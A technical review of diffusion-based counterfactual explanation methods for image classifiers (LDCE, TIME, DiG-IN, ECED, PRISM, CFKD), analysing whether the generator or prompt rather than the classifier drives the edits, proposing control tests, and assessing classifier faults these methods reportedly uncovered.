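Methods like LDCE add noise to the image and then remove it, and the denoiser replaces the details hidden by the noise with ones that were common in its training images. For example, suppose that some feature of the training images follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the image to explain has the unusual value 4. Adding noise turns this into $4\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ plus zero-mean noise. For this distribution, an ideal denoiser that takes many small deterministic steps returns the noisy value unchanged, so the regenerated feature is $4\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ on average. At LDCE's starting step, Stable Diffusion's noise schedule gives an $\alpha_t$ of roughly 0.45, so the feature moves from 4 to about 2.7, a third of the way to the training average, without any influence from the classifier.

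When a generator edits an X-ray unlike the images it was trained on, it could make a patient's unusual anatomy look more typical. If the classifier's label flips, the viewer may conclude that the classifier had relied on the unusual anatomy, even though the change in anatomy came from the generator.

LDCE distorted some bodies and faces when it edited ImageNet pictures, so this can happen even with fairly ordinary photographs. Some edits were also blurry. Farid and colleagues suspect that domain shift is partly responsible, along with the weaknesses of Stable Diffusion itself.

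They also found that LDCE struggles when the target class is very different from the original. This may be due more to the settings than to the generator. They suggest strengthening the classifier's guidance, weakening the distance term or starting from more noise. The first two let the edit drift further from the photograph. The third takes longer and, by the calculation above, erases more of whatever is unusual in the image.

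### The class name

LDCE's filter relies on the generator's response to the class name. If the generator has learned no useful association with that name, the response is close to meaningless, and the edit would reflect an arbitrary part of the classifier's gradient.

A class name that the generator associates with the wrong concept could be particularly misleading. ImageNet has separate classes for the bird and the machine called a crane, but the prompt "a photo of a crane" does not distinguish between them. In mammography, a "mass" is a lump, but in web captions it may be a church service. The filter would then favour the parts of the gradient that fit the wrong concept, and a viewer would attribute the odd result to the classifier.

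The text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, may be less of an obstacle than expected. Chambon and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion's encoder, CLIP, with encoders trained on medical text, and the generated X-rays did not improve. However, the new encoders' output had to be translated into CLIP's format, which may have put them at a disadvantage. With CLIP unchanged, the researchers could teach the model "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs) from a handful of X-rays, either by learning a new token, as TIME does, or by fine-tuning the denoising network. A separate classifier recognised the presence or absence of the fluid in images from the better of these models with 95% accuracy. So CLIP could apparently represent the term well enough, but the model had not learned to link it to the right kind of picture.

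Learned tokens avoid the need for a name, but they don't help much if the class has no definite appearance. TIME's poor results on driving scenes, which come from a collection called BDD100k, illustrate this. Jeanneret and colleagues found that TIME did worse than even DiME on every measure when the classes were "stop" and "move forward":

| Method | FID | Similarity (S³) | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
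| TIME | 51.5 | 0.765 | 0.15 | 81.8% |
| DiME | 7.9 | 0.946 | 0.24 | 90.5% |
| ACE, L1 | 1.0 | 0.997 | 0.75 | 99.9% |

DiME stays much closer to the original image than TIME does, even though DiME, unlike ACE, doesn't restore original pixels. TIME's sampler can reproduce a photograph up to the autoencoder's error, so most of the change to the scene must come from swapping the class tokens. "Stop" can mean a red light, a pedestrian or a car in front rather than one particular object, and the class tokens probably capture everything that tends to differ between the two sets of scenes, including the type of road and the traffic. The context tokens, which TIME had learned from the same driving scenes, did not prevent this.

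Jeanneret and colleagues still consider the edits useful for debugging. In one, the red lights disappeared and motion blur appeared when the label changed from "stop" to "move forward". In others, new objects appeared in front of the car when the label changed to "stop". These are plausible clues, but the images also changed in many other ways. They conclude that such scenes need specially designed methods. Street photographs are common on the web, so this result probably reflects crowded scenes and vague classes more than unfamiliar images.

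### A control without the classifier

There is a simple way to find out how much of a flip comes from the generator. Run the image through the generator without the classifier's guidance and see whether the prediction moves anyway. Three runs separate the three sources of mismatch:

1. Encode the image and decode it. Any change in the prediction comes from the autoencoder.
2. Encode it, add as much noise as the explanation method does, denoise it with an empty prompt and decode it. Any further change comes from the denoiser.
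3. Repeat the second run with a prompt that names the class the image already has. If this moves the prediction away from that class, the generator probably misunderstands the name.

The second and third runs should use the same random noise as the real edit. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the target class has a probability of 0.05 for the original, 0.10 after the first run, 0.45 after the second and 0.90 in the finished counterfactual. Then 0.40 of the total rise of 0.85 had nothing to do with the classifier's guidance. In that case, it makes more sense to compare the counterfactual with the regenerated image than with the original, because the differences between the counterfactual and the regenerated image come from the guidance. The control takes little compute because it needs no gradients.

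Neither Jeanneret and colleagues nor Farid and colleagues (2023) report such a run. The closest measurement comes from Bertrand and Cardei, who also regenerated their lesion crops with a diffusion model by adding noise up to half of the schedule and then removing it. About 40% of the benign-or-malignant predictions changed, and the AUC fell by 0.253. The predictions shifted towards "malignant" on average, so if a counterfactual method used this generator to turn benign lesions malignant, regeneration alone would cause some of the flips.

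The AUC fell steadily as more noise was added. It hardly changed at 5% of the noise schedule but dropped by 0.292 at 70%. LDCE starts at 38%, between these two levels.

For masses, one type of lesion, the AUC dropped from 0.802 to 0.461 on the regenerated images. The classifier may be guessing, because Bertrand and Cardei's confidence interval for the drop implies a new AUC between about 0.38 and 0.54, a range that includes chance (0.5). They instead interpret the result as worse than chance and conclude that the regenerated images systematically mislead the classifier.

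These figures don't apply directly to Stable Diffusion. Bertrand and Cardei trained their diffusion model from scratch on about 2,500 crops, and a large pretrained model might regenerate images much better, or much worse if the images are unlike its training data. But their model was trained on mammograms and received the lesion's label as a condition, so the control is necessary even when the generator comes from the right domain.

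### Adapting the generator to one image

*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) presents ECED, a three-stage method that fits part of Stable Diffusion to each image before editing it.

ECED first uses ScoreCAM, which produces a heat map of the pixels behind a prediction, to find the region that supports the original label, and treats everything outside it as background. It then runs 500 optimisation steps, adjusting the compressed background and the decoder's weights to make the decoded background match the photograph. Finally, it repeatedly adds a little noise (5 steps out of 50), denoises the image with a prompt for the target class, puts the fitted background back and uses the classifier's gradient to update the compressed foreground.

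Over 100 images, the mean squared error in the background was 0.0050 after the second stage and 0.0081 in the finished counterfactuals. Luu and colleagues saw essentially no change in the background.

This addresses the autoencoder's errors only outside the edited region. The second stage measures only the background, so it doesn't prevent the adapted decoder from drawing the foreground differently. The denoiser and the prompt can still cause the problems described above, though starting from little noise should limit those caused by the denoiser. ECED also derives the mask from the evidence for the original label, so if the classifier recognises the target class by something outside the mask, ECED can't add it.

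Luu and colleagues say ECED's main drawback is its running time, about 150 seconds per image on an A100 graphics card. They report 184 seconds for ACE, the same figure Farid and colleagues measured on a different card, so it isn't clear that ECED is faster. Users also have to set the heat map's threshold by hand. In a test on 100 images, raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 made the changes sparser but reduced the flip rate from 100% to 95%.

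ECED was tested only on ImageNet animals and celebrity faces. Luu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion's denoising network for faces, partly to improve FID, even though faces are common on the web. ECED's FID of 7.56 for smiles was still worse than that of ACE's L1 variant, and they attribute the gap to their fine-tuning strategy.

### Adapting the generator to a field

A more thorough remedy is to retrain the denoiser on images from the relevant field. Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) did this for chest X-rays in *PRISM*. They fine-tuned the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on CheXpert, which has more than 200,000 X-rays, and left the autoencoder and text encoder unchanged. CheXpert has labels but no captions, so they turned the labels into sentences such as "chest x-ray of a patient showing pleural effusion, cardiomegaly", and they edit an X-ray by changing the sentence.

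In a version of the no-guidance control, Kumar and colleagues inverted X-rays and regenerated them without an edit, and a classifier's scores barely changed. This suggests that the autoencoder and the inversion have little effect on the scores, but the result doesn't carry over to methods that add random noise, because inversion aims to reproduce the image. The corner text still came out wrong, as expected with the original autoencoder.

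PRISM is not an explanation method in the same sense as LDCE, because no classifier guides its edits. Kumar and colleagues regard this as an advantage. In one of their examples, a classifier-guided edit of an X-ray with pleural effusion left the diseased area unchanged, but the classifier, which had associated the disease with a medical device, classified the result as healthy. That edit fails as a realistic picture of a healthy chest, but it reveals more about what the classifier relies on than PRISM's edit does.

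One could add the classifier's guidance to PRISM's generator, but fine-tuning also teaches a generator the correlations in its training images. When Kumar and colleagues asked for an X-ray without cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, the pacemaker disappeared too, because the generator had learned to associate pacemakers with enlarged hearts. The pacemaker stayed when they asked for the removal of pleural effusion from an X-ray that showed both conditions. In a counterfactual, a missing pacemaker would suggest that the classifier used pacemakers as a shortcut, even if it ignored them. In another example, removing medical devices made the patient look more female. A generator trained on the field's own images fits them better, but if the classifier learned from the same collection, it is hard to tell whether an edit reflects the generator's correlations or the classifier's.

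Zeid and Bender's method, SCE-LITE-HQ, uses pretrained generators. For faces it uses Stable Diffusion 3, but for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides, they switched to PathLDM, a text-conditioned latent diffusion model for microscope images of tissue. Their edits changed the prediction of a separate smoothed classifier for 47.5% of the slides. SCE, whose generator is trained on the dataset, reached 50.5%, and the three other methods reached between 19% and 44%. Zeid and Bender also report a large gain in accuracy when they used the edits to correct the classifier. They don't report results for Stable Diffusion 3 on the same slides, so we can't tell how much switching to PathLDM helped.

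Zeid and Bender call their approach dataset-agnostic. This describes the algorithm, which works with either generator and doesn't need a new one for each dataset, but it fits the generator less well, because someone has to train and publish a model for each field. A manufacturer that inspects its own unusual parts may not find a suitable one. A generator for a whole field is still more useful than one for a single dataset, because it can serve many classifiers and its makers don't need access to the classifiers' private training images.

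Another option is to do without a generator. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, argue that using one makes it hard to separate the classifier's decision boundary from what the generator has learned about realistic images. In their tests on brain scans and skin lesions, a diffusion model trained on the same data sometimes returned a completely different sample. To change a healthy-looking image, their method finds the most similar image that the classifier labels as diseased and identifies which of its pixels were responsible for that label. It then shifts the pixels in a small patch of the healthy-looking image towards the values of those pixels, and enlarges the patch if the label doesn't flip.

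This succeeded for 85% of the brain scans, more than the diffusion model or an older generator-based method achieved within the same distance. However, nothing ensures that the altered patch looks like a tumour or anything else a doctor would recognise. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to expose cases in which a medically meaningless change is enough to produce a diagnosis. Their method also needs a varied set of reference images from the field, which a general-purpose generator was supposed to make unnecessary.

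## Does the classifier or the prompt decide what changes?

DVCE's robust classifier shows how a helper model can dominate an explanation. Farid and colleagues compared its gradient with the target classifier's over 100 denoising steps for 100 images, and 97.73% of the pairs were more than 60° apart. DVCE starts to project at 30°, so it almost always blended the two classifiers. They concluded that the robust classifier substantially influences the edits, and that one cannot attribute the visible changes to the target classifier alone.

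The angles are weaker evidence than they look. Each gradient consists of 196,608 numbers, and two random directions in that many dimensions are almost always within one degree of a right angle. Farid and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. The projected direction also contains a lot of the target classifier:

$$u = \cos 30^\circ\; v + \sin 30^\circ\; w_\perp.$$

Here $v$ is the target classifier's gradient and $w_\perp$ is the part of the robust gradient perpendicular to it, both scaled to length 1. Since $\cos^2 30^\circ = 0.75$, three quarters of the squared length always lie along the target classifier's gradient.

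DVCE's edits look much the same without the target classifier, which suggests that a classifier can supply most of the gradient but little of the visible change. This is probably because most of an ordinary classifier's gradient is fine noise that the generator removes or that people can't see, while a robust classifier's gradient has recognisable shapes. To find out what decides the edit, one has to change an input and look at the result.

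LDCE, TIME and DiG-IN have no robust classifier, but their prompts and learned tokens are in a similar position.

### Realism and faithfulness

The problem is older than text-to-image explanations. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* that a method that uses a generator for realism relies on the generator to learn what realistic examples look like, so the results may look plausible without describing the classifier. They call a counterfactual plausible if it could have come from the real images of the target class, $p(x|y')$, and faithful if it could have come from $p_\theta(x|y')$, the distribution implied by what the classifier has learned about that class.

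In one example, three methods altered an image of a handwritten nine so that a small digit-recognition network would classify it as a seven. One result was almost identical to the original, another looked like an adversarial example, and the third, made with a generator, looked much more like a real seven. The network gave "seven" a very high probability in all three cases, so we can't use its output to judge which picture best shows what it has learned.

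To measure faithfulness, Altmeyer and colleagues draw samples from the classifier. They start with a random image and repeat the step

$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\nabla E(x_j) + \varepsilon\, r_j,$$

where $E$ is the negative of the classifier's raw score for the target class and $r_j$ is fresh noise. The further a counterfactual is from these samples on average, the less faithful it is. This would be hard to use with photographs. Samples drawn in this way from an ordinary ImageNet classifier would probably look like noise, so the most faithful picture might mean nothing to a person. Some of the realism has to come from outside the classifier. The concern about prompts is narrower, because a prompt also tells the generator which class the edit is for.

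Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, try to take the class information from the classifier alone. They extract the photograph's features from the classifier, move them straight across the boundary between the two classes, and train a network to generate an image from the result. But when they penalised distance from the original photograph, this network learned to make adversarial changes, so they replaced the penalty with one that ties distances between images to distances between features. The method also requires suitable images to train the network.

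### Omission: the shortcut that the prompt leaves out

A prompt can keep an explanation from revealing a shortcut that the classifier uses. To test their method SCE, Bender and colleagues created a shortcut in a collection of celebrity portraits by adding a small copyright tag to the bottom right corner, so that the tag correlated with smiling. A classifier trained on these pictures can use both the mouth and the tag to predict smiling. If someone explains this classifier using LDCE with the prompt "a photo of a smiling person", the prompt provides a lot of information about the mouth and presumably none about the tag.

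Let the classifier's gradient be three times as strong in the tag's cells as in the mouth's cells. With the 55° threshold that Farid and colleagues first used for faces, an unrelated gradient passes the filter in 15.6% of cells. If two thirds of the mouth's cells pass, the average push on a tag cell, relative to a mouth cell, is

$$3 \times \frac{0.156}{0.667} \approx 0.70.$$

The tag was the stronger feature for the classifier but becomes the weaker one in the edit. At the later version's 90° threshold, half of the tag's cells would pass and the ratio would be at least 1.5, so the omission would be milder. Both figures assume that agreement in these cells varies randomly from step to step. If the prompt's direction consistently points elsewhere, the cells receive no guidance.

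A person would then see a new smile and perhaps a smudge in the corner. They would probably conclude, correctly, that the classifier uses the mouth, but they would miss the flaw.

Even without a filter, DiG-IN may miss a classifier's weakness if Stable Diffusion can't draw the images that would reveal it, as Augustin and colleagues acknowledge. DiG-IN's penalty on background changes may also cause it to miss weaknesses that involve the background.

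Methods that don't use a prompt can also fail to change the feature the classifier relies on. Bender and colleagues also trained a classifier on synthetic squares, and it learned to rely on the brightness of the background instead of the square. They measured how often successful edits changed this dominant feature, relative to how often they should. A score of about 100 is ideal. Among the prompt-free methods, SCE scored 103.9, ACE 36.7, FastDiME 7.4 and DiME 0.

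### Insertion: features the classifier didn't need

DiG-IN includes a good example, from an experiment with a different purpose. Augustin and colleagues started with pictures of a fireboat and an American alligator and optimised Stable Diffusion's inputs to activate one component of an ImageNet classifier's features. Earlier work had linked this component to water and foam. The surface of the water changed and the classifier now labelled the pictures "great white shark", although no shark appeared.

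Suppose someone asks DiG-IN for an ordinary counterfactual from "fireboat" to "great white shark". DiG-IN replaces the class name in the caption, and Stable Diffusion draws a shark where the boat was. The classifier has surely learned something about sharks as well as water, so its confidence in the new class may already be high. The classification loss is then close to zero, so it causes little further change, and the distance term keeps the water as it was. Changing the water would have been enough to flip the label, but a viewer who sees this edit concludes that the classifier looks for fins and jaws. The edit makes both errors, since it inserts the shark and omits the foam.

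LDCE is less prone to insertion because all the guidance that passes its filter comes from the classifier's gradient. However, a classifier of photographs usually responds to many features. If its gradient pushes weakly towards a fin and strongly towards foam, the prompt may favour the fin, and LDCE's rescaling then strengthens it. Insertion in LDCE would therefore mostly consist of exaggerating features to which the classifier responds only weakly.

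TIME is the most exposed, because its tokens can absorb anything typical of a class.

### Why the usual scores miss both errors

The formula for FID does not include the target classifier, so a well-drawn shark gets the same score whichever classifier it is supposed to explain. The flip rate depends on the classifier only through its final label, and both the smile and the shark flip that label.

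If the classifier relies almost entirely on the shortcut, an edit that leaves the shortcut out will fail to flip the prediction, so a low flip rate could reveal the omission. But a target class that is too far from the original would also lower the flip rate.

Correlation difference has a similar weakness. LDCE had the best values in Farid and colleagues' comparison on faces, with 1.68 for smiles and 4.02 for age, compared with 1.82 and 4.29 for DiME. But a generator that has learned which facial features usually occur together could score well without guidance from the classifier.

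Bender and colleagues argue that a low-quality counterfactual that correctly reveals the classifier's features is worth more than a high-quality one that doesn't. The second would usually get better standard scores.

### How much does the classifier contribute?

The best argument for LDCE is that it uses the prompt only to select which parts of the classifier's gradient to keep. This is an advantage over methods that start from a picture generated from a prompt. But most of DVCE's update, measured by length, also came from the target classifier's gradient, and Farid and colleagues rightly didn't accept that as proof of the classifier's influence on the picture.

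DVCE was tested directly by removing the target classifier. LDCE can't run without a classifier because the prompt would have nothing to select from, so the nearest equivalent test is to replace the classifier with a random network.

Some direct evidence for DiG-IN comes from the two word swaps that left the classifier's confidence near zero until optimisation raised it. One replaced "Walker hound" with "redbone", another dog breed. The image kept its layout, and optimisation added the new breed's missing features. The other replaced "head cabbage" with "cauliflower" and blurred the fingers in the photograph without producing a proper cauliflower. Augustin and colleagues report that word swaps also change more of the picture than necessary.

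So the classifier's gradient does contribute. But Augustin and colleagues chose these two examples to show how word swaps fail, and they don't report how often that happens in a larger set. The cauliflower example is also ambiguous. Stable Diffusion had drawn the cauliflower badly, and the gradient of almost any good classifier might have repaired it, so the repair may not reveal anything specific to the classifier being explained.

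In other examples the prompt clearly had more influence than the classifier. "Clumber" is a breed of spaniel, but Stable Diffusion doesn't associate the word with a dog, and the swap produced a person. The optimiser then restored the background but could not turn the person into a dog. In another case, swapping in "brown bear" or "American black bear" considerably changed the structure of a polar bear photograph. Optimisation recovered the original structure for the brown bear but not for the black bear.

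These examples suggest that in DiG-IN, the prompt largely determines which object appears and how the picture is arranged, and the classifier then corrects the details. Those details may be what matters for closely related dog breeds, but for a boat and a shark, the prompt has already determined the most important change.

### Class information from outside the classifier

*FiRe* leaves LDCE and other prompted methods out of its comparisons because of this outside information, but doesn't test whether the information makes the edits unfaithful. *FiRe* also uses outside help, including a pretrained image generator and a perceptual loss. But a generator without a prompt isn't given the edit's target class. It may add raised cheeks once the classifier has started a smile, because the two usually occur together, but it won't start the smile itself. Zeid and Bender use Stable Diffusion 3 with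 no prompt in their guidance.

A prompt can also bring in social stereotypes. Farid and colleagues warn that biases in Stable Diffusion may show up in the counterfactuals and make them misleading. For example, when Bender and colleagues used SCE to explain a classifier for blond hair, some edits changed the hair and others changed features associated with being male or female. They took this as a sign that the classifier used gender as a shortcut.

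If an auditor repeats this with a prompted generator that associates "blond person" mainly with women, the edit might make a man's face more feminine even if the classifier uses only hair. The auditor would then attribute the generator's bias to the classifier. The edit could look exactly the same if the classifier does use gender, so the image alone can't show whether it does. A generator that doesn't associate the class name with gender could also hide a real bias in the classifier, just as it could hide the copyright tag.

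Farid and colleagues report how many facial attributes LDCE changes on average, but not which ones. A simple check would be to edit the same portraits with the prompt alone and count how often a separate network detects a change of gender, age or skin tone. If these changes are equally common in the edits guided by the classifier, they are poor evidence about the classifier.

### Tests that separate the two influences

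Six experiments could show how much each side contributes:

| Test | If the classifier decides | If the prompt decides |
|---|---|---|
| Change the classifier, keep the prompt and noise | The edit changes | The edit stays much the same |
| Randomise the classifier's weights | The features of the target class disappear | They remain |
| Use a wrong prompt | The edit still shows the classifier's target class | The edit shows what the prompt names |
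| Edit with the prompt alone | The result differs from the guided edit | The two look alike |
| Plant a known shortcut | The edit adds or removes the shortcut | The edit changes only the usual features of the class |
| Try the edit on a classifier trained without the shortcut | The new classifier often keeps the original label | It usually gives the target label as well |

Farid and colleagues show LDCE with four kinds of classifier, but each uses a different image dataset, so the prompts and photographs change too. Augustin and colleagues kept the photographs and target classes fixed while switching between four ImageNet classifiers. They found that the guiding classifier can strongly affect the picture, but they judged this by eye. Measuring the effect requires a baseline, because new random noise also changes an LDCE edit. The classifier's influence is small if switching classifiers with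 the same noise changes the edit less than rerunning one classifier with different noise.

DiG-IN also supplies a stronger version of this test, with generated pictures instead of edited photographs. For two classifiers $f$ and $g$, Augustin and colleagues maximised

$$p_f(y|x) - p_g(y|x),$$

then swapped the roles of $f$ and $g$, starting from the same prompt and the same initial picture. With an adversarially robust transformer as $f$ and a standard one as $g$, the objects kept their shapes but acquired smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. With the roles reversed, the textures became richer and the shapes changed. In another pair, a close-up of a cat's face with large green eyes convinced only a vision transformer that it was a tabby, while a more distant view without visible eyes convinced only a ConvNeXt.

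The prompt can't explain these differences because it was the same in both runs. They show that a classifier can steer Stable Diffusion strongly when the objective rewards disagreement between classifiers. An ordinary counterfactual objective has no such reward, so changes that come from the prompt may be enough to satisfy it. One could add the second term to it, using a reference classifier as $g$. A smile that comes from the prompt would then raise both classifiers' confidence and barely improve the objective, so features specific to $f$ would have more influence on the image.

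*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced tests that randomise a model's weights or its training labels to check heat maps that mark the important pixels of an image. Some of the heat maps looked convincing but were insensitive to the model or its training data. Väth and colleagues later applied weight randomisation to DVCE and found target-class features in some edits made for a random network. The generator may explain part of that result. They started from half-noised photographs and used similar pairs such as cheetah and leopard, so denoising alone could sometimes have turned one animal into the other. A run without classifier guidance would have shown how often this happens.

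Randomising the whole network is important. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) reports that randomising only the upper layers leaves some activation statistics nearly unchanged, so the explanations can stay similar. It also warns that a method can score well just because its explanations contain random components.

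TIME would probably pass this test without being faithful, because passing shows only that the classifier has some influence on the edits. A random network sorts the photographs arbitrarily, so the tokens would not learn to represent a smile, and the edits would no longer involve smiles. But TIME would still make the same candidate edits for two trained classifiers that agree on every label.

**Using a wrong prompt.** The person who appeared in place of the Clumber spaniel is an accidental example of a wrong prompt, and there the edit followed the prompt. A deliberate test of LDCE could set the classifier's target to "cougar" and the prompt to "a photo of a Persian cat". If the edit adds a flat face and long fur, those features come from the prompt. An empty prompt is less informative for LDCE because the difference between the two noise predictions is then zero and has no direction, so the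 filter can't compute an angle. The sensible equivalent is to switch the filter off, as Farid and colleagues did.

The Walker hound and the cabbage are two published cases of editing with the prompt alone. TIME comes close to doing this on a large scale, and its high flip rate on smiles suggests that a flip on this task is very weak evidence that guidance from the classifier was necessary. For a fair comparison, the prompt-only edits should change the photographs about as much as the guided ones. Otherwise, the effect of a stronger edit could be mistaken for the effect of the classifier.

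**Planting a shortcut.** This is the most informative test because the right answer is known in advance. In the portraits with copyright tags, Bender and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and tried to flip its labels with four methods:

| Method | Flip rate | Flips that also hold on a copy of the classifier | Errors removed by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
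| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 69.6% |

The last column shows how much the classifier improved after a simulated teacher, who knew the true features, used the edits to correct it. DiME had a high flip rate, but its edits hardly improved the classifier. All four methods use dataset-specific generators and no prompt, so the results don't show what LDCE, TIME or DiG-IN would do with the tag.

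The design could also measure insertion if the classifier were trained on portraits where the tag alone determines the label and smiles are equally common in both classes. Any smile that appears in an edit towards the "smiling" label would then be an insertion. The original design, with both features available, measures omission by counting the edits that flip the label without changing the tag.

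For scoring, Bender and colleagues used a copy trained to imitate the original classifier. Such a copy can expose adversarial changes but not insertions, because a well-drawn smile should flip the prediction of any competent smile classifier.

Adding only the tag should change the original classifier's prediction but not that of a new classifier trained on portraits without the tag, while adding a smile should change both. Disagreement over the tag suggests that the explanation is correct, provided that the copy trained to imitate the original also changes its prediction. Someone who looked only at the new classifier might dismiss a correct explanation as adversarial.

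In their later work on DiDAE, Bender and colleagues show why it helps to check a direction with pictures instead of trusting its name. For a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, they kept only edits that flipped the real classifier and demonstrably changed the intended feature. An automatic labelling tool had called one direction "bin", but in the edited images it changed the body of the railway car. Anyone prompting a text-to-image model with "bin" would have been asking for something else.

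Most of these tests appear to be missing from the literature on the prompted methods. The LDCE paper reports no tests with a random network, a wrong prompt, the prompt alone or a planted shortcut. The DiG-IN paper includes the change of classifier and a few prompt-only edits, but gives no rate for either over a representative sample. Such tests would be practical to run. At the roughly 39 seconds per image that Farid and colleagues measured, running LDCE with a random network on 100 photographs would take a little over an hour on one graphics card.

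## Have these explanations found real faults in classifiers?

A few of these explanations have found real faults, although the evidence for each case is thin. An edited image only suggests a fault. To confirm it, researchers have to show that the classifier fails on photographs the generator did not create or edit. Retraining can then show whether the fault is fixable, but most published cases don't include this step.

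### Three errors in ResNet-50

Farid and colleagues took photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified and used LDCE to edit them towards the correct class. One edit gave a young bald eagle a white head. Bald eagles only develop white heads as adults, so the researchers suspected that the network misses young eagles because their heads aren't white. Other edits suggested that it confuses painted wooden spoons with maracas, and closed-toe sandals with running shoes.

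To test these ideas, they tried to generate more examples with InstructPix2Pix, a text-guided image editor, but it often failed to follow the instructions. They then collected 50 photographs of each kind from the web. ResNet-50 misclassified 88% of the eagles, 74% of the spoons and 48% of the sandals. They retrained the network's last layer on ImageNet plus half of the new photographs and tested it on the other half. They report that the error rates fell by 40%, 32% and 16%, respectively.

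The paper doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative reductions, but percentage points are much more likely given the sample size. Each test set had 25 photographs, so the three figures would correspond to exactly 10, 8 and 4 photographs. A 16% relative reduction for the sandals would require eliminating three of 19 errors, with 19 of the 24 misclassified sandals in the test half.

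If the test halves started near the overall error rates, the retrained network still misclassified about 48% of the eagles, 42% of the spoons and 32% of the sandals. The improvement on sandals could be luck. If retraining changed four predictions, and each change was as likely to be a new error as a correction, all four would be corrections one time in 16. For ten changes, as with the eagles, the chance is about one in 1,000. Farid and colleagues don't report a control that retrains the last layer without the new photographs, or the effect of retraining on the rest of ImageNet.

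The proof comes from the web photographs because the edited images aren't enough to establish the hypothesis. LDCE's prompt named the correct class, so the generator could have added the white head because of the prompt alone. Even a perfectly faithful edit explains only one picture. The web photographs don't depend on Stable Diffusion, and they could have refuted the hypothesis if ResNet-50 had recognised most of the young eagles.

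These results show that the classifier makes the error, but they don't show why. Young bald eagles lack the adult's white head, but they also have mottled bodies and dark beaks, and any of these differences could be the cause. Photographs of adults with the head out of frame would test the head's role more directly, with adults from the same web search as a baseline, but the paper gives no figures for either. Adding young eagles to the training images should reduce the error whichever feature caused it, so the retraining doesn't identify the cause.

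### CLIP and the stone viaducts

Augustin and colleagues used DiG-IN to look for errors in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with each class name and choosing the best match. As in their comparison of transformers, the researchers generated images on which the two classifiers, CLIP and a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet, disagreed.

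CLIP labelled waffles "waffle iron", stone bridges "steel arch bridge", and spoons on a wooden table "wooden spoon". It also chose the label "space bar" for an image of those words in front of an outer-space background. Augustin and colleagues think the class names are the likely cause, because an image can match a name well by showing only some of the things named, or by showing them in the wrong combination.

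CLIP made all four errors on real photographs too. These were found by searching LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images, for phrases such as "an image of arch bridge". Such a search returns the images that best match the phrase, which are probably the ones most likely to mislead CLIP, so it shows that the errors occur but not how often. ImageNet's validation images give a better measurement. CLIP labelled seven of the 50 viaducts (14%) "steel arch bridge".

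They made counterfactuals only at this point, by editing misclassified viaducts towards the correct label. In the two examples they show, CLIP's confidence in "viaduct" rose from 0.00 and 0.18 to 0.99, and the edits mainly changed the shape of the arches. They conclude that CLIP separates the two classes by arch shape, which would explain why it mislabels narrow stone bridges. This is still a hypothesis, but one could test it by sorting real viaducts by arch shape and comparing the error rates. They didn't attempt a repair, although rewording the class name would be easy to try.

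### Sand, dry grass and a missing orange chest

DiG-IN's edits of single neurons have also pointed to faults. In an ImageNet ResNet-50, one neuron that contributes to "fiddler crab" responded to sand. When Augustin and colleagues raised its activation, the sand in the photograph became more prominent, and when they lowered it, the sand disappeared. The crab hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed dramatically. They found the same pattern with dry grass and "prairie chicken".

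Before DiG-IN, other researchers had marked both neurons as spurious after inspecting heatmaps and artificially enhanced images. The enhanced images showed what the neurons respond to only as unnatural patterns, and DiG-IN made it much clearer. DiG-IN's reversed mask favours such background edits, but the large change in confidence is still informative. Augustin and colleagues infer that sand without a crab could trigger the label. Photographs of empty beaches would test this directly.

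Other suggested faults have not been checked on photographs. DiG-IN generated images of empty wine glasses that a ConvNeXt labelled "goblet" and a vision transformer labelled "red wine". Motzkus and colleagues concluded that the dataset or the model needed adapting after a CoLa-DCE edit gave the brambling an orange chest. They based this on one photograph and didn't collect others of bramblings with pale chests.

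The reliability of such hypotheses in general is hard to judge because the researchers chose which ones to present. None of these papers reports how many edits the researchers examined, or how many plausible hypotheses failed on real photographs. A better study would draw misclassified images at random, record the hypothesis each edit suggests, and only then collect photographs to test it. It should also ask people to guess the cause from the misclassified photographs alone, since someone who looked through the eagles that ResNet-50 failed to recognize might have noticed, without any edits, that many were young.

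### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Farid and colleagues repaired ResNet-50 with new photographs, but one can also retrain a classifier on the edited images themselves. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe a procedure for this called counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues.) It works as follows:

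1. For each training image, make a counterfactual that flips the classifier's label.
2. Show the original and the edit to a "teacher", who decides whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, add the edit to the training set with the original label.
4. Retrain the classifier, and repeat if necessary.

The smile classifier that relies on a copyright tag is one example. The edit changes its prediction for an unsmiling portrait to "smiling" by making the tag more visible, and leaves the mouth alone. The person still isn't smiling, so the teacher labels the edited portrait "not smiling", and it joins the training set with that label. After enough such additions, the tag no longer predicts the label, and the classifier has to use the mouth.

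The paper calls this edit a "false counterfactual", though it correctly explains the classifier. If the edit had drawn a smile instead, the teacher would have accepted it, and it would not have weakened the shortcut. With a prompted generator, the smile could come from the prompt, and the edit would then be useless here, however realistic it looked.

The teacher can be a person, but most of the experiments use an "oracle", a second network trained on images without the spurious correlation. This makes large experiments practical and reproducible, but it avoids much of the difficulty, because anyone with enough unbiased images to train an oracle could use the oracle as the classifier. In a small test on synthetic squares, a human teacher and a program given the relevant pixels also improved the classifier, while a teacher that answered at random reduced its performance to chance.

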